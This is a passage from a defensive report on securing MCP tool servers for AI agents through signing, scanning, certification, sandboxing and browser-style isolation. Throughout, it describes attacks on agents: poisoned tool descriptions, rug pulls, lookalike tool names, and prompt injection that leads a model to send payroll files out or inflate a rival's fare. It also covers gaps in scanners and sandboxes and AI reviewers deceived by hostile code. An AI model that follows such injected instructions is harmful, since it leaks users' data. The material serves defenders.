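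The provider controls the gate and decides which program states are acceptable. Ding and colleagues assume that the gate is honest but that the application behind it may not be. That assumption suits a reputable company whose deployment has gone wrong, such as a mail provider with one compromised machine. A hostile recognition company would also run the gate and could approve a program that copies invoices. The design exists as a paper and a Python prototype. Its main experiments simulate the evidence about the running program, though an optional component checks evidence from a software-emulated security chip.

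### Expiry, revocation and lost keys

A signature remains mathematically valid after the signer changes their mind or loses control of the key. Expiry dates limit the damage without any further action. Revocation can withdraw trust before then, but only if hosts receive notice of it.

ACLE-MCP relies mostly on its short leases expiring, after which a provider that no longer qualifies cannot get a new one. AttestMCP's sample certificate lasts a year, so Maloyan and Namiot need revocation. They propose that authorities revoke a compromised server within four hours in an emergency and within 24 hours otherwise, and that hosts receive updates hourly. Even if everyone met the emergency target, a host could keep trusting a stolen key for about five hours after the report. In ETDI, the identity provider can revoke a tool's credentials.

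Under MCPS, an authority can publish a signed list of revoked passports or answer queries about individual ones. Hosts get the address of this service from the authority, since a hostile server could direct them to a fake service that approves every passport. If the service is unreachable and the host has no answer from the past five minutes, the host must refuse the passport, so an outage at the authority can stop legitimate tools from working. Revocation checks are required at L4 and off by default at L1 to L3. In the invoice example, the worker's L3 host would keep accepting a revoked passport until it expired, unless someone had turned the checks on.

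Metere's assertions have neither an expiry date nor a means of revocation, which he lists as future work. Only the signing key can expire. If a signer approves a bad server by mistake, the host's operator can delete that server from the local register, but every other operator has to do the same. Removing the signer's key from the trust root would also cut off every other server the signer had approved with it. In the stricter edition, the trust root locks at startup, so removing a key means restarting the host.

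A publisher needs a new signing key that hosts will accept if it loses its only copy of the old one and can't sign updates, or if the old one is stolen and it has to stop the thief from signing them. In Sharif's proposal, the publisher requests a new passport that includes a hash of the old public key, and the authority then revokes the old passport. A thief could compute the same hash because the key is public, so the authority needs some other proof of ownership, such as control of the server's address.

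Sigstore avoids most of the risk of stolen signing keys because its keys last only minutes. An attacker can still steal the developer's account and sign packages as the developer until the developer recovers it. The public log will contain all of those signatures, but the developer has to check it to find them.

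## Scanning and certifying published servers

A signature identifies who released a server, but finding out what the server does requires examining it. Security companies and catalogue operators offer to do this for users. *Listing* a server means publishing its name and location in a catalogue. *Scanning* means examining it for signs of danger, usually with software. *Certification* is a third party's statement that a server met a stated standard at the time of the examination. A catalogue can list a server that nobody has scanned, and a clean scan counts as certification only if the examiner states the standard the server had to meet.

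### The case for one shared check

Most users can't read code. To check the recognition server herself, the office worker would have to read its program, the libraries it uses and every later version. One competent examiner can do this for a given version on behalf of everyone who installs it. The examiner can study a published package without the publisher's cooperation, and the worker doesn't have to notice anything.

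Another reason to automate reviews is that registries hold far more entries than people could check by hand. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites an earlier study that analysed 67,057 of them. Cisco adds that when an agent picks a tool by its description, software makes the decision to trust it, and a compromised tool affects every agent that calls it. Docker (2025) cites a package that impersonated `postmark-mcp`, a server for sending email, with one added line that secretly copied outgoing mail to an attacker. The mail still went out, so users had little reason to suspect anything, but a reviewer comparing the code with its stated purpose could have spotted the line.

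### Publisher, code and dependencies

MCPInspect, a research tool introduced in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025), begins scanning a server before downloading its code. It sends a request to the server's link to confirm that it works, then checks with GitHub that the account named in the link still exists, because a stranger may be able to claim an abandoned account and inherit its listing. If MCPInspect finds a problem, it alerts the user. Otherwise it downloads the code.

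*Static analysis* examines code without running it. MCPInspect looks for functions that can do harm when an attacker controls their input, and identifies which tools use them. Theft is harder to find this way because the code can look ordinary. Contacting the internet is normal for a mail tool, for example, but not for one that only checks the spelling of an email address.

Cisco's scanner compares a tool's code with its stated purpose. It treats every argument the tool receives as untrusted and traces it through functions and files to sensitive operations such as network calls. A language model compares this trace with the documentation and flags undisclosed behaviour. Cisco uses both methods because rule-based tracing can't determine what is normal for a particular tool, and a language model alone can miss paths through the code or invent them.

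This comparison covers only the published code. Suppose the recognition company publishes a small local package that uploads each image to its own service, and the description mentions the upload. The code then matches the description, but nothing in the package shows what the service does with the invoice afterwards.

Scanners can also look up a server's dependencies in lists of known vulnerabilities. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification, has the gateway send each package's name and version to OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, and keep the answer for an hour. If OSV is unreachable, the gateway logs the error and returns an empty result. A package with no known flaws also produces an empty result, so a program that ignores the log can mistake an unchecked package for one that passed. This conflicts with the specification's rule that every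 component must deny on error.

### Tool definitions

Cisco argues that scanning code alone misses threats in the text that the model reads. Microsoft's draft also checks each tool definition, in this order:

1. Hidden text, such as invisible characters, comments and encoded passages.
2. Wording that resembles commands, attempts to gain extra rights, or web addresses designed to carry data out.
3. Suspicious schemas, including odd field names, too many parameters, or instructions inside a field's description.
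4. References to other servers, and tool names almost identical to those on other servers.

For the last check, the scanner counts the single-character edits needed to turn one name into another, and reports an attack if the count is two or fewer. This would catch many lookalikes, but it would also flag honest tools. Turning `send_mail` into `read_mail` takes two edits, so the scanner would report an attack if one server offered `send_mail` and another offered `read_mail`.

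Fixed rules give the same answer every time, but an attacker can reword an instruction to avoid them. Cisco's *MCP Scanner* therefore also offers a language model as a judge and Cisco's commercial detection service, and users can run any combination. A language model can recognise an instruction in unfamiliar wording, but it is vulnerable to prompt injection because it has to read the hostile text to judge it.

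### Trial runs with planted data

A scanner can also run the server with fake data and monitor its behavior. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) tests whether a server's tools access files they shouldn't read. Its scanner first screens the source code and infers which files each tool needs. It then plants synthetic credentials on a controlled machine and replays three cases, including malicious requests and a harmless control. The control helps separate misuse from normal operation, and the scanner resets the machine between cases so one can't affect the next.

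A trial run can reveal behaviour that static analysis can't follow, for instance because the analyser doesn't support the programming language, as *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) found with servers written in JavaScript. But the scanner has to trigger the behaviour first. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) generates a user request for each tool and runs it through a real host, such as the code editor Cursor. A language model sorts the results, and people check them and settle disagreements by majority vote. The study adds that planted markers, which make stolen data easy to recognise, don't work for every tool.

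A server can also turn malicious after it passes a scan. In the WhatsApp demonstration described earlier, the malicious server changed its instructions after its second use, according to the NSA. A scanner that connected once would have received only the harmless version. Snyk's scanner checks each server once by default, though users can raise the number.

### Comparing versions

To catch later changes, Microsoft's gateway stores hashes of each tool's description and schema, much as MCPS clients do. If either changes, the gateway must report it as a rug pull at its highest severity, "critical".

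A separate component in the same draft compares complete lists of tools and gives a changed description the lowest severity, "info". An operator who reads only that component's alerts could miss the change an attacker is most likely to make. The component also fails unsafely, because when a comparison fails, it adopts the current list as the new baseline and reports no change.

Docker ties each server it builds to a *commit*, an exact state of the source code identified by a hash. Developers can move a label such as "latest" to different code, but a commit's hash always refers to the same code, so a review of that commit always applies to the code that Docker's reviewers examined.

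### Local packages and hidden code

What a scan can find depends heavily on whether the code is available.

| Check | Local package | Remote server with hidden code |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Account, link and package name | Control of the address |
| Code and dependencies | Everything in the package, but not the services it contacts | Nothing |
| Tool definitions | Usually available only after starting the server | Whatever the server sends to the scanner that day |
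| Trial run | Files opened, network connections and results | Results only |
| Later versions | Changes to code and definitions | Changes to definitions and visible results |

Scanning a local server can itself be dangerous. Most scanners must start the server to get its tool definitions, so its startup code runs before the scan is finished, as *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) points out. Snyk warns its users about this and recommends scanning unfamiliar servers inside a sandbox. By default, its scanner shows the command that will start each local server and waits for approval. This safeguard depends on users reading the command before they approve it, which inattentive users may not do. Cisco's scanner can instead read tool definitions from a saved file without starting the server, but someone must first have obtained that file safely.

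Users of Cisco's scanner can't run the code comparison on a remote server and must rely on the scanner's other engines. *Exposed by Design* also stresses that servers in use can differ substantially from their registry entries, so it tests live ones. It confirmed 640 servers on the internet and put 414 of them through full behavioural testing.

Even a live test would probably miss a server that steals data carefully. A scanner could send the recognition server a planted invoice and receive the correct total, but it couldn't see whether the company kept a copy. It could put a fake login in the invoice and watch for anyone using it, but that wouldn't catch a company that only stored the figures. The company can also see where requests come from and could treat a known scanner better than a customer.

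### What the official registry checks

The MCP project runs its own registry, which was still in preview in late 2026. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the registry stores descriptions of servers and pointers to them, while package registries such as npm and PyPI hold the code. Publishers must prove they control a GitHub account or domain before using a name based on it. For some package types, the package itself must also contain the matching server name, which makes it harder to list someone else's package as one's own.

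The official registry leaves scanning to the package registries and to *aggregators*, marketplaces that copy its data and may add ratings or checks. Hosts are supposed to read from these marketplaces, not from the registry itself. Socket, a security vendor, quotes Antanavicius, one of the project's developers, as saying that the team was postponing source-code scanning and defences against poisoned definitions until after the first version. Publishers agree in the registry's terms of service that others may scan their code.

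This arrangement leaves a gap for remote servers, which may have no published package for npm or PyPI to scan. In that case, any examination depends on the marketplaces. A hostile recognition company with its own domain could meet the naming rules and list its server in the official registry without anyone testing what the server does.

The maintainers don't present the MCP Registry as a safety guarantee. At launch, Model Context Protocol (2025) invited the community to report malicious servers so that maintainers could remove them. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation" and states that maintainers remove malware, illegal content, spam and servers that don't work, but keep servers with security vulnerabilities. Maintainers mark a removed server's entry as deleted, but the entry usually remains readable, and each marketplace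 decides whether to drop it. Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions* advises anyone who finds a malicious server to report it to the package registry as well.

### Catalogues that review servers

Docker examines code before publishing it. Every night its software looks for new commits to the local servers in its catalogue and opens an update request for each changed server. Two AI coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, then review the changes. One published review of 23 commits to a toolkit from the payments company Stripe rated the overall risk as medium. Under Docker's rules, a critical finding blocks the update, a high or medium one produces a warning, and lower ones pass.

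Docker assumes that hostile code may deceive the AI agents that review it. Each agent works in an isolated container on a read-only copy of the code, without direct internet access, and a separate proxy holds the keys for the AI service. Docker's software keeps only a report and a list of labels from the agent's output. These measures prevent a deceived agent from stealing secrets or altering code, but the agent could still write a favourable report. In December 2025, people at Docker read the reports and made the final decision. Docker planned to approve most updates automatically once it had tuned the criteria, which would make it more likely to approve code wrongly rated "low risk".

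Docker also marks each server as coming from a known publisher or from the community, and reviews both kinds. The mark helps users judge where a server comes from, but it isn't a safety rating.

Anthropic's directory of connectors for its Claude apps relies partly on contractual duties. Anthropic's terms require publishers to keep meeting its directory policy, which may change, and to investigate vulnerability reports with reasonable care. Anthropic can remove a server at any time for any reason. These duties give honest companies a reason to maintain their servers, but a dishonest company can agree to them and break them, at the risk of removal if Anthropic finds out.

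Some catalogues show users a graded result. ClawHub, a public catalogue of add-ons for the agent OpenClaw, uses audit labels that include Pass, Review, Warn and Malicious. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, moderators can hold or hide listings that appear unsafe, and signed-in users can report them.

### Scanners for users and companies

Snyk and Cisco make scanners that people can run themselves. Snyk's Agent Scan, which succeeds a scanner by Invariant Labs, finds the agents installed on a computer, reads their configuration files, connects to the servers listed there and examines the servers' tools. It sends tool names and descriptions to Snyk for analysis, and Snyk says it doesn't store the contents or results of tool calls. Companies can run it in the background across many computers. Agent Scan requires a Snyk account, whereas Cisco's open-source scanner can run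 its pattern rules without an account.

A company can also put the scanner in a gateway, so that employees don't have to run it. The open-source MCP Gateway Registry scans MCP servers, A2A agents and packaged skills. Microsoft's draft goes further and scans every result that passes through the gateway for commands addressed to the model, leaked credentials, personal data and suspicious web addresses. The operator chooses whether the gateway blocks the result, removes the offending part or only logs it.

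Blocking is the default. The draft counts email addresses as personal data, so an invoice that included the supplier's email address would trigger a finding, and the office worker might never receive the total.

### What a certificate would have to settle

Approval by these catalogues isn't strictly certification, because it doesn't combine a stated test with an expiry date for the result. The catalogues' terms and those of the audited passport proposed in MCPS differ in what they cover.

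| Approval | What it tells the user | Who does the checking | What happens after an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official registry listing | The publisher controls the name | The registry, for names only | The publisher adds a new entry |
| Docker catalogue | Docker reviewed a particular commit | AI agents and Docker staff | Docker reviews the changes |
| Anthropic directory | The publisher accepted Anthropic's terms | Anthropic | The publisher must keep meeting the policy |
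| MCPS level L4 (proposed) | An authority audited the server's security | The trust authority | Hosts reject changed definitions by default, but code can change unnoticed |

An assessor would first need a standard to test against. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), a draft from an industry group, sorts nearly forty threats into twelve categories and lists controls for them. It could serve as a starting point, but much of it concerns the customer's setup. An assessor can check a server for poisoned tool definitions, but a certificate for that server could not cover users who approve everything or unauthorised servers that a company doesn't know it has, both of which are also on the list.

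Deciding who should pay is also difficult. Docker pays for its AI reviews and manually starts those for outside submissions so attackers can't use up its credits. If publishers paid for certification, assessors would have a reason to pass their customers. If users paid, many would wait for someone else to fund a check whose result everyone could use.

How long a certificate should last depends on where the server runs. A certificate for a local package can name the exact commit, so the examiner's findings about that code don't go out of date. The code may still become unsafe when researchers discover flaws in its dependencies, and some developers will no longer be around to fix them. The NSA notes that many popular MCP servers no longer have active maintainers, and advises organisations to prefer supported projects and apply their strictest code audits. An expiry date would at least force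 someone to re-examine unmaintained servers.

A certificate for a remote server goes out of date sooner, because the operator can replace the program the day after the audit without changing the server's address or tool definitions. An attestable server like the one described earlier could tie the audit to the running code if the host checked the hardware attestation at each connection and refused any program the auditor hadn't examined.

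## Running every server in a sandbox

Scans are used to predict a server's behavior, while a *sandbox* limits that behavior by restricting the files, network destinations and programs that the server's process can reach. This works even if nobody knows whether the publisher is honest.

### Why a local server has the user's rights

A host usually launches a local server as a *subprocess*. By default, the operating system gives the server the same rights as the host, which normally has all the rights of the logged-in user. *AgentBound* by Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) explains that many servers run this way so that they can reach files, databases and the network. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes the same arrangement in production systems and calls these servers "unprivileged", meaning that they lack administrator rights.

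That does little to protect the office worker's payroll files, because they belong to her own account. A recognition server on her laptop could open those files, use access keys stored on the laptop, contact any address and start other programs. No consent prompt would appear, because the model isn't involved in these actions.

Bühler and colleagues give the example of a server that looks up places on Google Maps. Its tool descriptions seem innocent, but its code assembles a different address from a list of numbers and sends requests there instead of to Google. A scanner might miss the disguised address, but a sandbox that allows the server to contact only Google's address would still block the requests.

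### Why confine trusted servers too

*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) proposes that companies run every server in a container or virtual machine, including those from well-known publishers. One reason is that a reputable publisher's software can still contain hidden malicious code. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) cite the XZ backdoor, which reached users in releases signed by a maintainer of a widely used compression tool.

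A server whose code isn't malicious can also do harm if the model misuses it. Bühler and colleagues describe an agent that writes documentation using two such servers, one to read and write files and another to fetch web pages. An attacker alters a tool description to make the model overwrite each file it reads and send the contents to an outside address. The attack fails because the file server has read-only access to the source code and the web server can contact only the documentation site.

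If every server runs in a sandbox, companies also don't need to keep a list of trusted publishers. But someone has to write a policy for every server, including the harmless ones.

### Containers, virtual machines, WebAssembly and kernel filters

A *container* gives a program its own view of the file system and network but shares the operating system's kernel (its core) with the rest of the machine. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* recommends read-only files by default, a list of approved network destinations, and limits on processor time, memory and disk space. Containers should also not inherit the machine's passwords or keys. Help Net Security's *ToolHive* (2026) describes an open-source system that runs each MCP server in its own container with a minimal permission file. It can also build the container for a server whose developers did not supply one.

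Because containers share the host's kernel, a flaw in the kernel or the container software can let a program escape its container. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) cites a flaw in runc, a component that many agent sandboxes rely on. The flaw, since patched, let a specially built container reach the host's files.

A *microVM*, or small virtual machine, has its own kernel, so a program inside would have to break through both that kernel and the virtualisation layer to reach the host. The open-source tool declaw runs MCP servers in microVMs built with Firecracker. The user adds a few words to the command that starts the server, and declaw blocks all network traffic except to the hosts the user lists. In declaw's example, a GitHub server may contact three GitHub addresses and the registry that supplies its code, and it receives one access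 token.

*WebAssembly* is a compact code format whose programs can reach the outside world only through functions that the surrounding software supplies, so a server compiled to it starts without access to files or the network. Glama's catalogue entry for *MCPGuard*, a security gateway unrelated to Meta's similarly named system, lists WebAssembly, Docker and Firecracker as interchangeable sandboxes, with Docker as the default. WebAssembly is harder to adopt for existing servers. Bühler and colleagues cite a finding that 93.3% of them are written in JavaScript or Python, whose interpreters would also have to run in WebAssembly.

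*Kernel filters* leave the server on the ordinary system and check its requests to open files, start programs or make connections. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) covers a sandbox that uses Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. Once either filter takes effect, the process can't remove it. The documentation for MCP Armor, another sandboxing tool, warns that Landlock's network rules match port numbers, not host names. Port 443 carries nearly all encrypted web traffic, so a rule that opens it for one service opens it for every other website too.

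Linux also has *eBPF*, which lets administrators load small programs into the kernel. Programs attached to the kernel's security checks can block an action before it happens. *Auditing MCP*, a presentation at the MCP Dev Summit, describes a design that blocks everything not on a list and lets operators change the list while the server runs. The design needs Linux 5.7 or later with a particular kernel option enabled.

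There is little evidence on which method is best for agents. Rashidi found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs and permission systems on the same benchmark.

### AgentBound

AgentBound has two parts, a *manifest* that lists the permissions a server needs and a sandbox that enforces the manifest. Bühler and colleagues drew the manifest's vocabulary from published uses of AI agents, Android's permissions and macOS's privacy controls. Its eighteen entries cover files, environment variables, program execution, the network, devices such as cameras, and a few others such as the clipboard. Bühler and colleagues call these entries capabilities, but each is only a permission in a list.

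The manifest comes with the server and lists general permissions, such as `mcp.ac.filesystem.read` for reading files. When the server starts, the user or agent developer narrows each one to a specific folder or web address. If the agent then requests something outside the manifest, such as environment variables for a server that listed only files, AgentBound stops the run. The server's developer can fill in details that never change, such as the address of the one service the server contacts, but the user must approve details that vary, such as folders, on each run.

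The server runs unmodified in a Docker container that starts with no permissions. The sandbox then gives the container access to approved folders, read-only where appropriate, and sets only approved environment variables. It also looks up the IP addresses of approved hosts and allows network traffic only to those addresses.

The network rules appear to have two weaknesses. AgentBound downloads and installs the server's package before it restricts the network, and packages can run code during installation. Since Docker attaches folders and environment variables when it creates the container, a hostile installer might read them and send their contents out before the restrictions begin. The rules also allow IP addresses, which unrelated websites often share, so permission to contact one site may also allow contact with others.

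Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that AgentBound can't stop an attack that stays within the manifest. If a poisoned tool description makes the model send money to the wrong recipient through an approved payment service, the policy allows every file and network request involved.

### MCPGuard-Dynamic

Meta released MCPGuard-Dynamic as open-source software on 27 May 2026. Aun and colleagues built it from the public code and report that it combines a proxy for tool calls, four eBPF programs that enforce limits in the kernel, and a policy on files, programs and destinations. A server that bypasses the proxy and opens its own network connection is still subject to the kernel checks.

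AgentBound keeps its container for the whole session. MCPGuard-Dynamic can reapply its policy at each tool call, but the server's process keeps running between calls and retains its memory. A recognition server that received a salary sheet in one call could keep the sheet and add it to its next request to its own approved service. Aun and colleagues tested a signed recognition tool that does this, and propose handling every call in fresh copies of the server, with each copy holding only the data its destination may receive.

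Nono also limits permissions to a single call, but focuses more on protecting passwords and keys. Luke Hinds, who leads the project, told Help Net Security that the tool gets a stand-in for the real key. A proxy outside the sandbox inserts the real key only into requests to the approved service, and the permission expires when the call ends. The mail server could send a message without holding the worker's mail token, though it could still misuse the connection during a call.

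### A policy for the recognition server

Return to the local package that uploads each image to the recognition company's service. In AgentBound's vocabulary, a suitable policy for it might look like this:

| Resource | Entry in the manifest | Limit when the server starts |
|---|---|---|
| Files | `mcp.ac.filesystem.read` | Read-only access to a folder that contains only the invoice |
| Network | `mcp.ac.network.client` | The recognition company's service |
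| Environment variables | `mcp.ac.system.env.read` | The access key for that service |
| Writing files, starting programs, screen, clipboard | None | Blocked |

With these limits, the server can't open the payroll files or contact another address, but the company still receives the invoice and can keep a copy. If the software could read images on the laptop, the policy could omit the network and the access key, and the server's code couldn't send the invoice out.

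The folder matters as much as the list of entries. If the worker approves her whole documents folder at the prompt, the server can read the payroll files and upload them to the same approved service. Her employer could prevent this by setting the folder in advance. *Anthropic Just Made the Case for MCP Gateways* (nate, 2026), a post for the gateway vendor Zuplo, describes a related problem with Cowork, one of Anthropic's agent products. Cowork allowed traffic to Anthropic's own programming interface, and data escaped through it.

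Even a sandbox with no network access leaves prompt injection possible, because the server still returns text to the model. If the model follows hidden instructions in that text to email out the payroll files, the file and mail servers may both stay within their policies. The mail server has to contact the mail provider, and a rule about network addresses doesn't restrict who receives the message.

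### What mandatory confinement would require

A host could refuse to start any local server without a valid manifest. This needs no change to MCP's messages, because the host already launches the server. capgate, an open-source tool, shows how the check could fit into existing software by converting a manifest into settings for Docker or for bubblewrap, a Linux sandbox. Developers can review the manifest alongside the code before the server runs. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a manifest that also has an expiry date and the publisher's signature, either of which a strict host could check.

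Most existing servers have no such manifest. A more lenient host could start them with no access to files or the network, but few would work. Bühler and colleagues generated manifests for 296 popular servers, and 83.1% of the manifests included outgoing network access. Letting users continue without the sandbox would keep those servers working, but it would return the decision to people who may approve everything.

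The check also has to run where a compromised agent can't reach it. *Governed MCP* notes that an agent in control of the host process can skip safety checks in the host's own code. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four popular OpenClaw-style agents and found that all of them enforced file permissions at the same privilege level as the code that processes input. Running the check in a separate sandbox process or in the kernel would be safer.

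Sandboxing also depends on a correctly written policy. Rashidi found that every enforcement method in his survey assumes an honest policy author. A hostile publisher could request far more access than its server needs, and the sandbox would allow it. Adam, Lu and colleagues, in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, combine sandboxes with automated code analysis that identifies what a tool does, so users don't have to rely on the publisher's description.

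### Which hosts confine servers by default

In late 2026, confining servers still depended largely on software that users or their employers added. MCP doesn't require confinement, and a September 2026 review by Help Net Security described a server installed by hand as having the machine's credentials and network access.

By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets processes read files and write inside the project folder but blocks network connections. Anthropic reported that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, according to nate. A sandbox covers only the processes that start inside it, so it protects against an MCP server only if the host launches the server there. A server inside could still read the payroll files, but it couldn't send them out directly.

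Other products confine the whole agent. Pirch and colleagues cite Docker Sandbox, which can wrap different agents, and Nvidia's NemoClaw, which wraps OpenClaw. This protects the rest of the machine, but local servers inside the same sandbox may be able to reach the agent's files and keys, and each other's. ToolHive avoids this by running each server in its own container. Installing ToolHive on a laptop isolates the servers, but Help Net Security notes that checking identities and keeping audit logs requires connecting it to other systems.

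### Remote servers

If the recognition company runs the server on its own machines, the worker's host has no process to confine. MCP Armor's documentation leaves enforcement to the remote provider. The company might sandbox its server well, but this would protect the company's machines from the server, and the company would still have the worker's invoice.

The host can limit which remote tools the model may call, as in Metere's design, and what the calls contain. Help Net Security's *Pipelock* (2026) describes a proxy for this purpose. The agent holds the secrets but has no direct network connection. All its traffic, including MCP and A2A messages, passes through the proxy, which holds no secrets. The proxy looks for 48 kinds of credential, even in some encoded forms, limits how much data may go to each domain and blocks anything it can't scan. The operator has to close every other route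 to the network, for example with firewall rules, or the agent could bypass the proxy.

Such a filter could stop a model from sending the worker's mail token to the recognition server. It can't protect the invoice, because the server needs the whole image to do its job. Limits on the amount of data sent help if an attacker tries to send thousands of payroll records, but a single salary sheet may be no larger than an invoice and so could stay within the limit.

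If the recognition company publishes its server's code, the worker's employer can run a copy in its own sandbox, even on a remote machine. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes a mixed arrangement in which companies run trusted servers locally and untrusted ones in central sandboxes, which are easier to monitor and update but slower to reach. If the recognition company keeps its code private, the employer can only decide which invoices to send.

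## The web browser as a model for agent applications

A sandbox limits one server at a time, but agents are useful because they combine several. Web browsers have handled a similar situation for decades. When a user opens a page, the browser immediately downloads and runs a stranger's code without anyone vetting it first, perhaps beside a page from the user's bank. Charlie Reis, who led part of this work at Google, describes the browser as "a platform designed to run untrusted code" in his lecture *Chrome Security / Site Isolation & Spectre* (Reis, 2019).

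In *IsolateGPT*, Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) argue that agent applications now resemble early browsers, with programs from many unrelated developers sharing one environment. They propose that hosts isolate these programs, as browsers do, and route interactions between them through a trusted program.

### How browsers keep websites apart

Browsers tell web pages apart by the same kind of origin that MCPS puts in its passports. An origin includes the scheme, so `http://www.example.com` and `https://www.example.com` are different origins. Under the *same-origin policy*, a script on one page can't read data from a page with a different origin. If the office worker has her bank and a game open in two tabs, the game's script can't read her balance, but she can still copy and paste it into the game herself. As Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*,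 the policy restricts automated transfers and leaves manual ones to the user.

The policy depends on the browser's code working correctly. Early browsers ran as a single program with all the user's rights, so a flaw in the part that displayed pages could expose her files. Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google built Chrome, split the program in two, a design Barth, Jackson and Reis describe in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*. A *rendering engine* reads pages, runs their scripts and draws the result inside a sandbox. A *browser kernel* stores cookies and passwords and deals with the network and the operating system. It acts as a *broker*, a privileged program that carries out requests for an unprivileged one after checking them. For example, it keeps a list of the files each rendering engine may upload.

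To test the idea, Barth and colleagues examined a year of published flaws in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari. Of the 54 that let an attacker run code of their choice, 38 were in components that Chromium runs inside the sandbox. They caution that counting flaws is an imperfect measure of security.

The design had two large gaps. The browser kernel left the rendering engine to enforce the same-origin policy, so an attacker who took over the engine could act as any website and read every site's cookies. Plug-ins such as Flash also ran outside the sandbox with the user's full rights, because existing websites relied on them. Local MCP servers usually run with the user's full rights today.

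*Site Isolation* closed the first gap. Chrome now puts pages from different sites in separate processes, even when one page embeds another, and the browser kernel withholds other sites' data from each process. A site is slightly broader than an origin, since `mail.example.com` and `docs.example.com` are different origins but belong to the same site. The reasoning behind this kind of design, according to Stanford University course notes, is that browser designers should plan for attackers taking over some page processes.

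Websites also need to cooperate, so browsers let them declare exceptions. With *cross-origin resource sharing* (CORS), a site's reply can carry a header that lists the other origins allowed to read it. A bank could use this to let its payments site read a balance without opening it to anyone else. Browsers also tie permissions to origins, so if the worker lets a map site use her location, other sites still have to ask.

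Extensions, which add functions to the browser itself, come with a manifest, much like AgentBound's, that lists the browser functions and websites they may use. The browser warns the user about the broader requests and blocks anything the manifest omits.

### The same parts in an agent host

Each of these parts has a plausible counterpart in an agent host.

| Browser | Agent host |
|---|---|
| Origin | One server, identified by its address or package |
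| Page process | A separate model context for each server's text, and a separate process for a local server's code |
| Browser kernel | The host's ordinary code, which holds the login tokens and sends every call |
| Same-origin policy | A ban on moving one server's data into a call to another |
| Cross-origin exception | A rule that lets a named server receive particular data |
| Permission tied to an origin | An approval that covers one server only |
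| Extension manifest | A list of the tools, files and destinations a server needs |

A *model context* is all the text that a model reads when it produces its next output. MCP uses a separate client for each server, much as a browser keeps pages separate, but the model usually reads data from all the clients in one context. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they examined fed trusted and untrusted data into a single context.

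Pirch and colleagues prefer to compare agents with operating systems. They liken the model to an untrusted user, tools to the system calls that programs make, and the host's code to the kernel that decides which calls to allow. The browser comparison treats the model more like a page's script engine, which may act on instructions in whatever stranger's text it has just read. Both comparisons imply that ordinary code should check the model's requests, but only the browser comparison implies that one agent should have several contexts.

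### IsolateGPT's hub and spokes

Wu and colleagues built a prototype with several contexts before MCP existed. Its "apps" resemble MCP servers, since each combines a description for the model with the address of a service that does the work. Every app runs in a *spoke*, a separate process with its own model instance and memory. A central *hub* takes the user's requests, chooses the apps and stores data from past conversations. Spokes can't contact each other directly. The hub and each spoke have an *operator*, ordinary code that passes messages in fixed formats. Operators don't run a model, so instructions hidden in a message don't change how they work.

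The invoice request would go roughly like this:

1. The hub's planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the available apps. It picks the mail app as the main one and the recognition app as a helper.
2. The hub opens a spoke for the mail app and, with the worker's permission, gives it the request and the data it needs.
3. The mail spoke finds that it needs text from an image. With her consent, it asks the hub for that function without learning which app provides it.
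4. The hub supplies the format that the request and the answer must follow.
5. The mail spoke sends the invoice. The worker approves, and the hub passes it to the recognition spoke.
6. The recognition spoke answers. She approves again, and the hub returns the answer to the mail spoke.

She must also approve the email itself, because sending it cannot be undone. One email could therefore require five approvals, although she can tell the hub to remember some of her answers.

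The fixed formats reduce how much she has to check. If the recognition app may return only a number, its answer can be 428.50 but can't contain an instruction to open the payroll files. Wu and colleagues suggest that spokes could check numbers and dates automatically. A person still needs to read free text, such as the full wording of an invoice. The hub also compares each request with the plan it made before any app ran. If the recognition app requested payroll data, the dialog would include a warning because the request wouldn't match the plan.

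Wu and colleagues tested IsolateGPT, using GPT-4 as the model, with 1,598 attacks in which apps tried to control each other or steal data. Against a similar system without isolation, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. Against IsolateGPT, 7.6% reached a permission dialog, and all of those dialogs included a warning. A careful user could have refused them all, but the test didn't measure how people respond. A user who approves everything would have had no protection from those attacks.

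In another test, the user asked for the cheaper of two rides, and one ride app instructed the model to add $10 to the other app's fare. This worked when both apps shared a context but failed in IsolateGPT, where the instruction reached only the model in that app's spoke. Some model still has to compare the fares, so IsolateGPT opens an extra spoke whose model reads both answers. The answers are no longer separated there, and safety depends on screening messages.

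IsolateGPT also doesn't try to stop attacks within a single app. A hostile email could still mislead the mail app's model about other messages in the same mailbox.

### Frames for server interfaces

The MCP Apps extension adopts the sandboxed *iframe* directly from the browser. An iframe is a frame that embeds one web page in another, and sandboxing it means the browser keeps the two apart. The recognition company might use the extension to supply a page that shows the invoice with the total highlighted and a button for correcting it, which the host displays in a sandboxed iframe.

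According to Model Context Protocol (2026), tools declare their page templates in advance, so the host can review them before anything runs. When the worker presses the button, the page sends the host an ordinary MCP message. The host can then log the action and ask for consent, as it would if the model had made the call.

The frame keeps the company's page code out of the rest of the host's window, including the conversation. The code could still display a fake consent prompt inside the frame. The frame doesn't affect tool results, which go to the model as before.

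### Google's agent in Chrome

Google has to solve the problem inside the browser because Chrome now includes an agent that works across websites. For example, it might collect ingredients from a recipe site and put them in a shopping cart on another. The agent acts in a browser where the user is already logged in to many sites. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, warns that an attacker who controlled an unrestricted agent could use it to bypass Site Isolation.

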